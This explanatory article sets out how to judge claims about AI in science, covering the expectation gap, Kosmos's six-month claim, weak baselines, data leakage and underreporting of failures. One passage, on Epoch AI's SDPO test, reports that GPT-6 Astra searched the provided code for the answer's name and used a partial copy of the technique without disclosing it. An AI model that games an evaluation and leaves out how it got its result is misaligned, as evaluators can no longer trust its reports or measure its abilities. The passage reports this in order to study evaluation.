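# Overhyped or underhyped? How to judge claims about AI in science, from AlphaFold to virtual cells and vibe proving

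## What "overhyped" and "underhyped" compare

Researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, write mathematical proofs, plan experiments and analyse the results. Company heads, funders and journalists disagree about how much this will change science, and they often call a technology overhyped or underhyped. Both words compare what people expect of a technology with what it will actually do.

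Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast, ended its 26 December 2025 episode, *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?*, with a quick game. The hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, named six technologies and asked Sam Rodriques to call each one overhyped or underhyped. Rodriques, a physicist by training, heads FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for research, and its spinoff company, Edison Scientific, which sells one such system, Kosmos.

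Five of the six are tools for research. AlphaFold 3 is one of a family of Google DeepMind models that predict protein structure, the shape that a chain of amino acids folds into. This shape largely determines what the protein can bind to. The previous model, AlphaFold 2, won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs.

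A virtual cell is a model meant to predict how a cell responds to a change. Current models mostly predict how gene activity shifts after a perturbation, a deliberate change such as turning a gene down or adding a drug.

Vibe proving means producing mathematical proofs by instructing an AI model. Some people then run the result through Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

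Laboratory robots handle samples and instruments. In self-driving laboratories, the most ambitious version, robots and software choose, run and interpret experiments in a loop.

Quantum computers, which are not AI, use quantum physics to perform certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot. Their physical units are so error-prone that engineers must combine many units into a single reliable one, called a logical qubit.

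The remaining item, the brain-computer interface, links a person's nervous system to a machine and is more a medical device than a research tool.

| Technology | Rodriques's verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe proving | Overhyped, if forced to choose | It drives progress in AI, but its direct usefulness is uncertain |
| Laboratory robots | Appropriately hyped | They will transform research, but the technology is far from ready |
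| AlphaFold 3 | Underhyped, with hesitation | Structure models already get a lot of hype, yet their effects will be very large |
| Virtual cells | Overhyped | The models are excellent, but each covers something narrow, and a true simulated cell is a long way off |
| Quantum computing | Overhyped | None |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Overhyped | Progress is real, but the devices of science fiction are further away than people imagine |

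Some of these verdicts look worse a year later, but all of them were unclear from the start, because nobody in the studio said whose expectations they meant or by what date the technology was supposed to meet them.

Rodriques called robots transformative but also said that the technology was not there yet. Both statements can be true only if the transformation is some way off. Expecting robots to have transformed biology by the end of 2026 was too optimistic, but 2045 may be about right. The verdict on brain-computer interfaces is only about timing. The date also mattered earlier in the episode, when Rodriques was asked about the claim that AI will cure all or most diseases. He called a decade "crazy" because clinical trials take years, but thought thirty years plausible, with the reservation that nobody knows whether it is possible at all.

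The objection to virtual cells, by contrast, is mainly to the name. People who hear "virtual cell" will probably picture a whole cell simulated on a computer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that describing AI in humanlike terms helps produce the misperceptions that hype depends on. If that is also true of "virtual cell", a plainer name would remove part of the overhype without changing the models.

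### The expectation gap

The comparison becomes usable once both sides of it have the same unit. Let E be the impact that a named audience expects of a technology by a named date, and let I be the best estimate of its impact by that date. The expectation gap is then

E − I

The technology is overhyped for that audience and date if the gap is positive, underhyped if it is negative, and what Rodriques calls "appropriately hyped" if it is near zero.

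Suppose an AI system designs antibiotics, and we measure its impact by the number of extra antibiotics that regulators approve because of it. The best estimate is two by the end of 2035 and nine by the end of 2045. Investors have read the company's presentations and expect six by the first date and eight by the second. The public has barely heard of the system and expects none by the first date and one by the second.

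| Audience and date | E | I | E − I | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, 2035 | 6 | 2 | +4 | Overhyped |
| Public, 2035 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Underhyped |
| Investors, 2045 | 8 | 9 | −1 | Slightly underhyped |
| Public, 2045 | 1 | 9 | −8 | Underhyped |

Calling the system overhyped is good advice for investors with a ten-year horizon, but in a popular newspaper it lowers expectations that were already too low.

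I is an estimate because the verdict has to come before the outcome. It is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The figure of two for 2035 could stand for a 20% chance of ten new antibiotics and an 80% chance of none. The most likely result would then be zero, so a zero in 2035 would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong. Often the range of possible outcomes is so wide that even the sign of the gap is in doubt. Ben-Tal (2026), in *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules*, judges that the modelling of proteins and similar molecules advanced more in the last five years than in the five decades before, but does not know whether the field has reached a plateau or will go on to transform medicine.

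Real audiences can be as far apart as the invented ones. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the work. It found that 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. The gap in the title is the difference between the two groups' expectations, not E − I, so a survey can measure it without anyone knowing what AI will do. But a gap this wide rules out a single verdict for everyone. If AI reaches that level by 2030, most of the adults will not have expected it, and if it doesn't, nearly all the staff will have expected too much.

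Expectations also change over time. The consulting firm Gartner introduced the "hype cycle" in 1995 to model this. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes the cycle as a bell-shaped curve in which excitement and social contagion raise hype to a peak, and hype then drops sharply once practical limits become evident. A technology may not follow this curve, but if it does, and the best estimate changes more slowly than expectations, it can be overhyped at the peak and underhyped a few years later. A verdict should therefore include both the date it refers to and the date it was made.

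Clearer Thinking, a website on reasoning and decision-making, defines hype differently, as how much people desire a thing, talk about it, find it exciting or hope to gain status from it. It compares that with the real value the thing produces. This definition is close to ordinary usage but works less well for deciding what to fund, because excitement and value have no common unit. A funder can rank technologies on each scale and look for mismatches, but can't tell how far off the expectations for any one of them are. Rodriques's answer on AlphaFold 3 also makes better sense as a claim about expectations, because he granted that people were very excited and still thought they expected too little.

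In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Intemann (2022) defines hype as communication that inappropriately exaggerates the benefits of a piece of science to a specific audience. The exaggeration need not involve a false statement or an intent to mislead. One of Intemann's examples is a 2016 Washington Post story about a stem-cell treatment for stroke, whose headline credited the experiment with helping a patient to walk. The study had eighteen patients, and its design could test whether the treatment was safe but not whether it worked. The article stated these limits, but Intemann argues that it could still lead readers to conclude that the treatment was effective.

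This account usefully describes what speakers do wrong, but exaggeration and an expectation gap can each occur without the other. An audience may expect too much of a technology that everyone described with care. A speaker can also exaggerate without raising expectations too high. Rodriques recalled on Hard Fork that in 2024 he used to predict that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) would generate most of the good scientific hypotheses by 2026 or 2027. He thought at the time that he was overhyping. By the end of 2025 he found 2026 ambitious but 2027 credible. If he is right, his deliberate exaggeration in 2024 gave his listeners roughly the correct expectation.

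Intemann argues that whether something counts as hype depends on value judgements, including what the communication is for. Counting how often an article mentions benefits and risks cannot replace those judgements, since an article may mention risks less often because they really are smaller or less likely. E − I also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which impact to subtract. Its sign could change depending on whether impact is measured by approved antibiotics, lives saved or papers published.

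### Capability, usefulness and impact

Two people who agree on the audience and the date can still misunderstand each other, because claims about a technology come at different levels. A capability claim is that a system can do a defined task to a defined standard. A usefulness claim is that researchers do better work with the system than with the best alternative. An impact claim is that the world outside research changes as a result, for example through more approved drugs. The subtraction works at any of these levels, as long as both terms are at the same level.

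A robot vacuum cleaner can be underhyped in capability and overhyped in impact. Imagine a buyer who doubts that it can find its way around chair legs and back to its charger, but hopes it will cut six hours of weekly housework to three. The machine manages the navigation every day, so for this buyer its capability was underhyped. But vacuuming took only half an hour of the six, somebody now has to pick the toys up off the floor first, and the stairs still need doing by hand. The household saves perhaps fifteen minutes a week, so the impact was overhyped. The buyer could not have predicted this from how well the machine steers.

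AlphaFold has produced a similar split among people who know it well. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* recalls a structural biologist who had been working out the shape of one protein by freezing cells and photographing them under an electron microscope. On seeing the AlphaFold database, the biologist felt the whole project was already finished. The anecdote is strong evidence of AlphaFold's usefulness to researchers, and it is consistent with the article's title, which is about AI's impact on curing cancer.

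Rodriques's doubt about vibe proving was also about usefulness. He questioned whether the proofs were worth much in themselves, but did not dispute that AI could write them. A listener could share his doubt and still believe that most people underestimated how good the systems were at mathematics.

Sorting claims by level also helps show where people disagree. Sacher and colleagues also asked people how much of their present job AI could take over by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, but they reason in much the same way about how those abilities would affect employment.

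### Modelling nature and modelling research

Rodriques also sorted AI in science by what it models. Some systems model the natural world by predicting the structure of a protein, or generating a new antibody or even the genome of a new virus. Others model how science is done, which includes reading the literature, forming hypotheses and drawing conclusions from data. Kosmos belongs to the second category, so Rodriques has a commercial interest in that category. When the hosts asked for the top three AI-driven advances of 2025, he included research agents and acknowledged that this meant including his own team.

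People without that interest make nearly the same distinction. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du calls language models that reason over text "scientists" and models that learn a physical system's behaviour from data "simulators". Du argues that reasoning is enough in fields with strong theory. Biology mostly lacks such theory: a human cell holds around ten billion protein molecules, whose individual identities matter, unlike those of gas molecules. Models in biology therefore have to learn from measurements, which are noisy, and slow and expensive to collect. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calls AlphaFold and similar models "natural law models" and contrasts them with the general-purpose language models that help researchers code, read and plan.

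The distinction between general-purpose and specialised models may not last. Some observers expect the general-purpose models to overtake the specialised ones eventually, as general methods that use more computing power have tended to do in machine learning. IFP replies that the specialised models are valuable now, and that general models would need the same scientific datasets. The two kinds already work together on the most sophisticated research platforms, where AI agents can use models of nature to develop and refine their hypotheses.

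Du complains that public discussion largely treats progress in language models as progress in scientific modelling as a whole. The distinction helps anyone estimating a gap avoid this mistake. Without it, someone who reads that a chatbot has become much better at reasoning may expect more of virtual cells, although the news contains no new measurement of any cell.

Of the five research technologies, AlphaFold and virtual cells are models of nature. Vibe proving and self-driving laboratories do part of a researcher's job, the first on paper and the second at the bench. Quantum computing fits neither group, although one of its hoped-for uses, simulating molecules, would compete with the models of nature. The two groups need different evidence. A model of nature has to match measurements that were not used to build it, whereas a system that does part of a researcher's job has to produce better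 results, or the same results sooner, even after counting the time spent checking its work.

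## Writing the claim so that it can be checked

Nobody can estimate an expectation gap for a claim that could never turn out false. Interviews seldom contain anything more exact than a promise to cure all disease, so an assessor usually has to write the checkable version. This takes four steps:

1. Find the original statement, usually in a paper or a launch announcement, and note who made it and when.
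2. Separate what it says about capability, usefulness and impact.
3. Give each part a measure, a comparison and a date.
4. Write down which result would make each part false, before looking at new evidence.

People often leave out the comparison. A tool that saves time compared with working by hand may save none compared with the general-purpose chatbot the laboratory already pays for.

The fourth step has to come before the evidence because people who test a model without fixed criteria adapt their expectations to whatever it produces, as Lampa (2026) argues in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*. Lampa's example is the excitement over models that write a working computer game at the first attempt. The training data is full of such games, so the feat is weak evidence of how well models do work that has few examples to copy.

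### Kosmos and the six months

A user gives Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research agent, a dataset and an objective. It runs in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, some agents analyse the data and others search the literature, while a shared record keeps them working towards the same goal. Kosmos then writes three or four reports. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

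The claim about Kosmos has changed as people repeated it. In the launch announcement of 5 November, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that test users estimated it could do in one day what would take them six months, and that 79.4% of its conclusions were accurate. They called human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and spent several paragraphs defending this one. On Hard Fork that December, Rodriques described a firmer measurement, in which collaborators who had already made the same findings reported how long the work had taken them. The caveats were gone by May 2026, when the company post *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) said Kosmos completed six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility".

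The technical paper, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), prints the questionnaire given to academic groups. It asked the scientists how long their laboratory would typically take, without AI tools, to generate findings like those in the report if it received the data on 1 January. The six months is therefore an estimate, not a record of time spent on the work. Seven answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Even if the seven scientists were a random sample, the true average could lie anywhere from about 3.8 to 8.4 months. But they were collaborators on the project, and the paper credits ten of its own authors with evaluating Kosmos's output.

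Rodriques and Hinks do have some evidence of the kind he described on the podcast. Kosmos reproduced three findings that had each taken scientists about four months. They concede that nobody knows how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding. For one of the three, they give conflicting accounts of whether the human result appeared before or after the training cutoff of Kosmos's underlying models, so the models may already have seen it.

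The company's other estimate adds up the hours of work. At 15 minutes a paper, 1,500 papers take 375 hours, and 166 data analyses at two hours each take another 332. The total is about 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. This figure measures how much work was done, so it would have risen to 6.2 months if Kosmos had read 3,000 papers and found nothing more.

Doing four months of work in half a day would still be remarkable, but only if the work is right. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. The counts below are those that fit the published percentages.

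| Kind of statement | Judged right | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos did worst on interpretations, which matter most because they are the claims about what the data mean. Only 19 were evaluated, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 36% and 77%. The test was also lenient in one respect, because evaluators had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct and judge only whether the conclusion followed. If errors in analysis and interpretation are independent, only about half of the interpretations would be both logical and based on a correct analysis.

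"80% reproducibility" is therefore a poor summary, because most readers would take it to mean that a second run gives the same findings four times out of five. Nobody measured that, and Mitchener and colleagues warn that repeated runs may not lead to the same discoveries.

The six-month figure also leaves out much of what a laboratory would want to know:

- **Labour.** The questionnaire asked for elapsed calendar time. Six months of that equals six months of one scientist's work only if exactly one person works on the project full time.
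- **Preparation.** The clock starts once the data have arrived, and Kosmos works best on data that somebody has already cleaned and labelled.
- **Checking.** A run produces three or four discovery narratives with about 25 claims each. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 20 of those claims are wrong, and the scientist doesn't know which.
- **Failed runs.** Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos often chases results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that they often run it several times on one objective.
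- **Human editing.** For a finding about Alzheimer's disease, the researchers ran 35 cycles, preferred the story that had emerged after eight, and rewrote its titles and summaries by hand before Kosmos generated the final report.

Because of these omissions, the figure mostly supports a capability claim, that Kosmos can produce findings that experts think would take them months. Many readers will take it as a usefulness claim, that a laboratory with Kosmos gets its results six months sooner. The announcement's only claim about impact is "The era of AI-accelerated science is here", which includes no measure or date.

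A checkable version could look like this:

| Level | Measure | Comparison | Date | False if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of 200 interpretations, from 20 randomly chosen runs, that outside experts accept after checking the analysis too | Human analysts' reports on the same data | End of 2027 | Kosmos scores over ten points lower |
| Usefulness | Scientists' hours per confirmed finding, counting preparation, checking and failed runs | Similar laboratories using the best other AI tools | End of 2027 | Kosmos saves less than a quarter of the hours |
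| Impact | Approved treatments that rest on a mechanism first proposed by Kosmos | What other researchers found independently by then | End of 2040 | There are none, or others found every such mechanism anyway |

The thresholds are examples, and they belong wherever the reader's decision would change. A laboratory spending $200 on a run, at the launch price, can accept a lower threshold than a funder considering paying for fewer postdocs. Edison hasn't committed to any of the three rows. The third is almost entirely the assessor's own, so a failure there would count against what readers inferred, not what the company wrote.

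Capability is the easiest to test. Laurent and colleagues describe a benchmark of 51 tasks. In each task, an agent analyses data to support or reject a stated hypothesis and is scored against a fixed rubric. Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances* lists a newer benchmark in which each task is the size of a whole research study. Both benchmarks let people compare agents on the same work, although the company that sells Kosmos built both.

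*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested Kosmos by turning three of its hypotheses about radiation biology into claims that could fail. Each test used genes picked at random from the same data as a comparison.

One hypothesis from Kosmos was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The claim failed because the correlation across four cell lines was weakly negative, and 76% of random gene sets did at least as well. A 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer had mixed results. It ranked patients better than about 98% of random scores, but many random scores separated high-risk from low-risk patients just as widely.

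The successful hypothesis was about a gene called CDO1, whose activity predicted how strongly 16 breast cancer cell lines switched on a group of genes after radiation. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well. But Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the dataset that Kosmos had already searched. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it stood out there, the gene was bound to beat most random genes in the same data, and only new data could confirm the link. Three hypotheses are also too few to estimate a success rate.

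### Measuring what people expect

Once the claim has a measure and a date, the assessor needs to know what people expect on that measure by then. Published forecasts are the most direct evidence because they can use the same unit as the claim. Surveys such as the one by Sacher and colleagues collect forecasts on broad questions about AI, and forecasting panels cover some narrower ones, but few people have published a forecast of something like hours per confirmed finding.

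The amount people pay is a rougher measure of their confidence. An investor who pays $10 million for a stake that will be worth $100 million if a system works and nothing if it fails probably sees at least a 10% chance of success, unless they plan to sell the stake to somebody more optimistic first. Purchases of Kosmos are much weaker evidence of confidence. Rodriques said on Hard Fork that scientists spend $5,000 or $10,000 gathering the data from an experiment, so a laboratory may add a $200 run without believing anything close to the six-month figure.

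The wording of press coverage is more informative than its volume, which measures attention and counts an article that mocks a technology the same as one that praises it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) checked 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories for advice, causal claims and conclusions about humans that went beyond the journal papers. It rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

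| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News containing it, if the release did | News containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study was observational, so it can't show how much of the news exaggeration the releases caused. A striking result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Exaggerated releases also did not clearly get more coverage. Depending on the kind of exaggeration, 50% to 59% of them led to at least one news story, compared with 43% to 52% of the others, and chance could explain the differences.

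The rates are also old, and practice may have improved since. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports such an improvement.

Sumner and colleagues used the journal paper as the baseline, so they could not count exaggeration in the paper itself. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for that exaggeration in 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences. Eight language models found the evidence for each claim in the rest of the paper and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without access to the peer reviews. James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the scores.

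To test whether such a model responds to wording, they rewrote one claim several ways without changing the evidence. The claim was about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move towards a central point during training. A version that said the researchers "formally prove" this scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version that called the movement "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

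As a check, two researchers each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That makes the scores good enough to flag sentences for a human reader, but not to rank individual papers. The score also measures only whether a claim fits the paper's own evidence. "Seven collaborators estimated six months" would probably score well because the Kosmos paper fully supports it, even though seven collaborators can show little about scientists in general.

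Wording is evidence of what an audience has read, but readers may not believe all of it, so an assessor who needs a number for E still has to ask people what they expect.

### When exaggeration counts as hype

Whether an exaggeration is hype in Intemann's sense depends on two value judgements. The first is which goals matter most in the setting. Researchers applying for a grant may reasonably stress the promise of their work, because the experts who read the application can evaluate the science. The public usually can't, so accuracy matters more in communication with the public, even if it reduces enthusiasm somewhat.

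The second is about how much evidence a claim needs, given the harm it could do if it is wrong. In 2020 several heads of state promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on studies with fewer than forty patients each. Patients who needed the drug for lupus or arthritis then faced shortages, and some people with COVID-19 refused to join trials of other treatments. Intemann argues that the evidence was far too weak to justify promoting the drug, given these risks.

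Exaggeration can also be pessimistic, which Intemann calls alarmism, and the same judgements apply. In the late 1990s the biologist Patricia Hunt warned about BPA, a chemical then common in baby bottles, after it had leached from plastic cages and damaged the eggs of laboratory mice. The evidence about humans was limited, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. But a needless warning would have been far less harmful than injury to many children, so it was defensible to warn on weaker evidence.

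On this account, the six-month claim could be acceptable in the launch announcement, which described the method and its weaknesses, but hype in the 2026 post, which gave a wider commercial audience only the figure. A research director who cut jobs because of that figure could do lasting damage.

### Two shortcuts: the hype cycle and Amara's law

Measuring expectations and impact separately is slow, and two popular rules seem to make it unnecessary. The first is Gartner's hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time. It rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology enters the mainstream. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) note in *The hype cycle model* that the cycle's supposed ability to forecast how technologies develop matters to companies planning their marketing.

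Past technologies have not followed the curve reliably. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) covers cases including internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concludes that the patterns "vary a lot". An analysis of Gartner's charts since 2000 found that few technologies went through an identifiable cycle, and that most of the important technologies were missing from the charts early in their adoption.

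Even a reliable curve would not be enough, because its vertical axis shows only expectations. In the notation of the expectation gap, it shows E but not I. Falling expectations look the same whether a technology is about to recover or disappear. Gartner allows for both, writing in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that a technology coming out of the trough "might" reach the plateau. On the same page, Gartner places generative AI past its peak. That may fairly describe the mood among Gartner's clients, but a funder can't use it to judge whether those clients' lower expectations are now too low or still too high.

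According to Amara's law, named after the American futurist Roy Amara, people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Unlike the hype cycle, the law compares expectations with effects, so E − I should be positive at first and negative later. In the invented antibiotics example, the investors fit this pattern but the public expected too little at both dates, so the law can hold for one audience and fail for another.

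It also leaves the short run and the long run undefined. Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, cite a similar saying that people overestimate what they can do in two years and underestimate what they can do in ten. They suggest that in AI the periods may now be six months and two years. A two-year forecast would probably be too optimistic under the original saying but too pessimistic under their version. Their own experience fits their version, because in 2023 they expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously, and two years later they believed they had done it.

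The law is also wrong about technologies that never work, because people overestimated those in the long run too. These failures are easy to forget, so the law looks more dependable than it is. It could serve as a starting estimate if somebody counted how often it had held for a defined group of technologies, including the failures. A forecaster would still need evidence about the particular technology to know whether it was an exception.

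## Testing the evidence that the technology works

Any estimate of a technology's impact depends on whether it does what its developers report. The developers usually have most of the evidence and gain the most from a good result. An assessor who can't repeat their experiments can still apply five checks to the published work.

| Check | Question | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong baseline | Did the method beat the best existing one on equal terms? | The comparison is with a slow, old or badly tuned method |
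| No data leakage | Could the test answers have reached the model in training? | The score falls on new patients, laboratories or years |
| Blind prospective test | Did the developers hand in predictions before they could know the answers? | Every score comes from public data |
| Full reporting | How many attempts failed? | The paper gives the best result but not the number of tries |
| Novelty and autonomy | Did anybody know this already, and which steps did people do? | The developers credit the AI without listing the human decisions |

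### A strong baseline

Physicists describe flowing air, water and plasma with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in space to how it changes over time. Computers usually solve them approximately by dividing space into a grid and time into steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answers faster.

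In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy (2025) describes switching to research on AI in 2018, as a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton. Papers kept reporting that AI solved fluid equations many times faster than standard methods, and he and his adviser hoped it could do the same for plasmas. But when he compared the AI with better standard methods, it was no faster or only slightly faster. The published timings could all have been accurate, but the researchers had compared the AI with weaker methods.

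He and his adviser then checked the field systematically in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). They found 76 articles claiming that AI beat a standard method at solving a fluid equation. Sixty of them (79%) used a weak baseline, two more may have done so, and 14 made a fair comparison. A fair comparison had to match the two methods on accuracy or running time and use a standard method that was efficient for that equation.

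A hypothetical example shows why accuracy matters. Suppose a standard method takes 640 seconds to simulate a two-dimensional flow with an error of 0.1%, while a neural network takes 6.4 seconds with an error of 1.6%. The network's developers report that it is 100 times faster.

The standard method can also give up accuracy for speed. If its grid spacing becomes four times wider, the grid has a sixteenth as many points and the simulation needs a quarter as many time steps, so the work falls by a factor of 64. For a common type of method, the error grows with the square of the spacing, so it rises from 0.1% to 1.6%. The two methods are now equally accurate, and the standard one takes 10 seconds. A more efficient standard method might take two seconds.

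| Standard method | Time | Error | Neural network (6.4 seconds, 1.6% error) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grid | 640 s | 0.1% | 100 times faster |
| Coarse grid | 10 s | 1.6% | 1.6 times faster |
| More efficient method | 2 s | 1.6% | 3.2 times slower |

Even the 1.6-fold speed advantage leaves out the computing time used for training. If the developers ran the fine-grid simulation 1,000 times to produce training data, those runs took 640,000 seconds. The network saves 3.6 seconds a run compared with the coarse grid, so it would need about 178,000 runs to make up that time.

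Real results have shrunk just as much. McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to rerun the comparisons in ten articles, and the standard method won in seven. One speedup fell from up to 1,000 times to 7 times. Another method went from 80 times faster than the standard one to slightly slower, and a third from 24 times faster to 10 times slower. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simple equations, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% is more representative because it covers every article they could find up to April 2023. When they were unsure about an article, they gave it the benefit of the doubt.

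The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speed-up is a reason to look closely at the baseline. Reading the abstract may not be enough, because in three articles it gave the result against a weaker baseline than the one in the main text or appendix. The method to beat can also be very simple, as it is for virtual cell models.

### No data leakage

A model can beat a strong baseline because its training data contained some of the test answers. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 chest scans, and 600 come from patients who also have scans in the training data. The model recognises those patients and gets 95% of their scans right, compared with 65% for new patients. The hospital reports an accuracy of 83%, but it should expect only 65% when it uses the model on new patients.

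This kind of error is common across the sciences. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, combined 22 earlier reviews and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by the time McGreivy wrote about it in 2025. Neither number is the share of all papers affected, because the lists include only papers that somebody checked for mistakes. The count rises when more people check as well as when more researchers make mistakes.

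Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Complex machine-learning models had appeared far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

Splitting the data more carefully prevents many of these mistakes. The hospital could keep each patient's scans together in either the training set or the test set, or train on scans up to 2024 and test on those from 2025. Even then, the score can mislead if readers apply it too widely. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, which proposes reporting standards for such research, warns against claiming without evidence that a model works outside the conditions of its test. The hospital's 65% might not hold at another hospital with different scanners.

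General-purpose language models are harder to check because they train on a large share of the public web, and outsiders rarely know exactly what the training data included. The safest test uses answers that were not yet public when training ended.

### A blind prospective test

In a blind prospective test, entrants submit their predictions before anyone outside the organisers has seen the answers. CASP, the contest that made AlphaFold's reputation, works this way with protein structures. McGreivy and Hakim want funders to set up similar challenges in other fields. They suggest problems that the scientific community agrees are worth solving, that standard methods can't solve or can solve only very tediously, and whose answers can be verified.

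*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers part of this, with shared datasets, fixed scoring and a hidden test set. One of the datasets contains sea surface temperatures. Hiding the answers makes it much harder to tune a model to the test, but the model could still have been trained on old temperature records from another source. Testing it on next year's temperatures would rule that out.

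Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to hide an entire discovery from the models it was testing. It chose a recent paper in which human researchers introduced SDPO, a training technique where a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the paper to invent a technique that beat a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while the technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

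Newer models came out before Epoch had finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of any model, though still below the original paper's. It had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", and it used a partial copy of the technique without mentioning it in its write-up. For that model, the test only measured how well it could carry out a known idea, not whether it could invent one.

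A hidden test is no longer valid once its answers enter a model's training data, so a score on it means little unless the reader knows the model's training cutoff. The test also covers only one discovery, and a model that fails to match SDPO might do much better on another problem.

Some claims seem too broad to test. Several companies and universities say their models can predict the effects of mutations nobody has ever observed. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, Salzberg (2026) argues that these claims are largely unfalsifiable, because billions of mutations are possible in the human genome and testing each one takes slow, expensive experiments. He adds that nobody has independently verified the predictions in the recent papers.

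The lack of independent verification is a serious weakness, but a laboratory could test the claims by picking 500 mutations at random, collecting the models' predictions and then measuring the effects. That would estimate a model's accuracy to within about four percentage points, however many billions of mutations there are. Many random mutations probably do very little, so the models would have to beat a baseline that predicts "no effect" every time.

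### Full reporting of failures

McGreivy was first disappointed by a different method, the physics-informed neural network, which builds the equation into the network's training. The paper that introduced it showed the method working on several classical problems. In 2019 he replaced one of these with another very simple equation, and the output looked nothing like the exact solution. After long tuning he got it right, but he couldn't get the method to work at all on slightly harder equations. A friend at another university had also failed.

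The original developers noticed that settings which worked well for one equation could fail for another, but they showed no examples of failure. McGreivy presented his own failed results only as a poster at an obscure conference. It took two years for anyone to publish a paper on how the method fails. By 2025 that paper had over a thousand citations, compared with 14,000 for the original paper, which suggests that many people had the same trouble.

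McGreivy and Hakim found a way to measure this underreporting. Researchers who simulate fluids with physics-informed networks generally know that the method is slower than standard ones. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, this group would mention it about as often as those whose AI was faster.

| Where the article compares speed or cost with standard methods | AI reported as faster or cheaper (76 articles) | Physics-informed networks (60 articles) |
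|---|---|---|
| In the abstract | 80% | 8% |
| Anywhere in the article | 100% | 12% |

The 100% figure follows from how they chose the articles, but the difference between the abstracts is very large. In a separate random sample, 220 of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results reported only positive ones, and none reported only negative ones. Someone who reads only the literature will therefore expect too much of the technology, even if everything they read is true.

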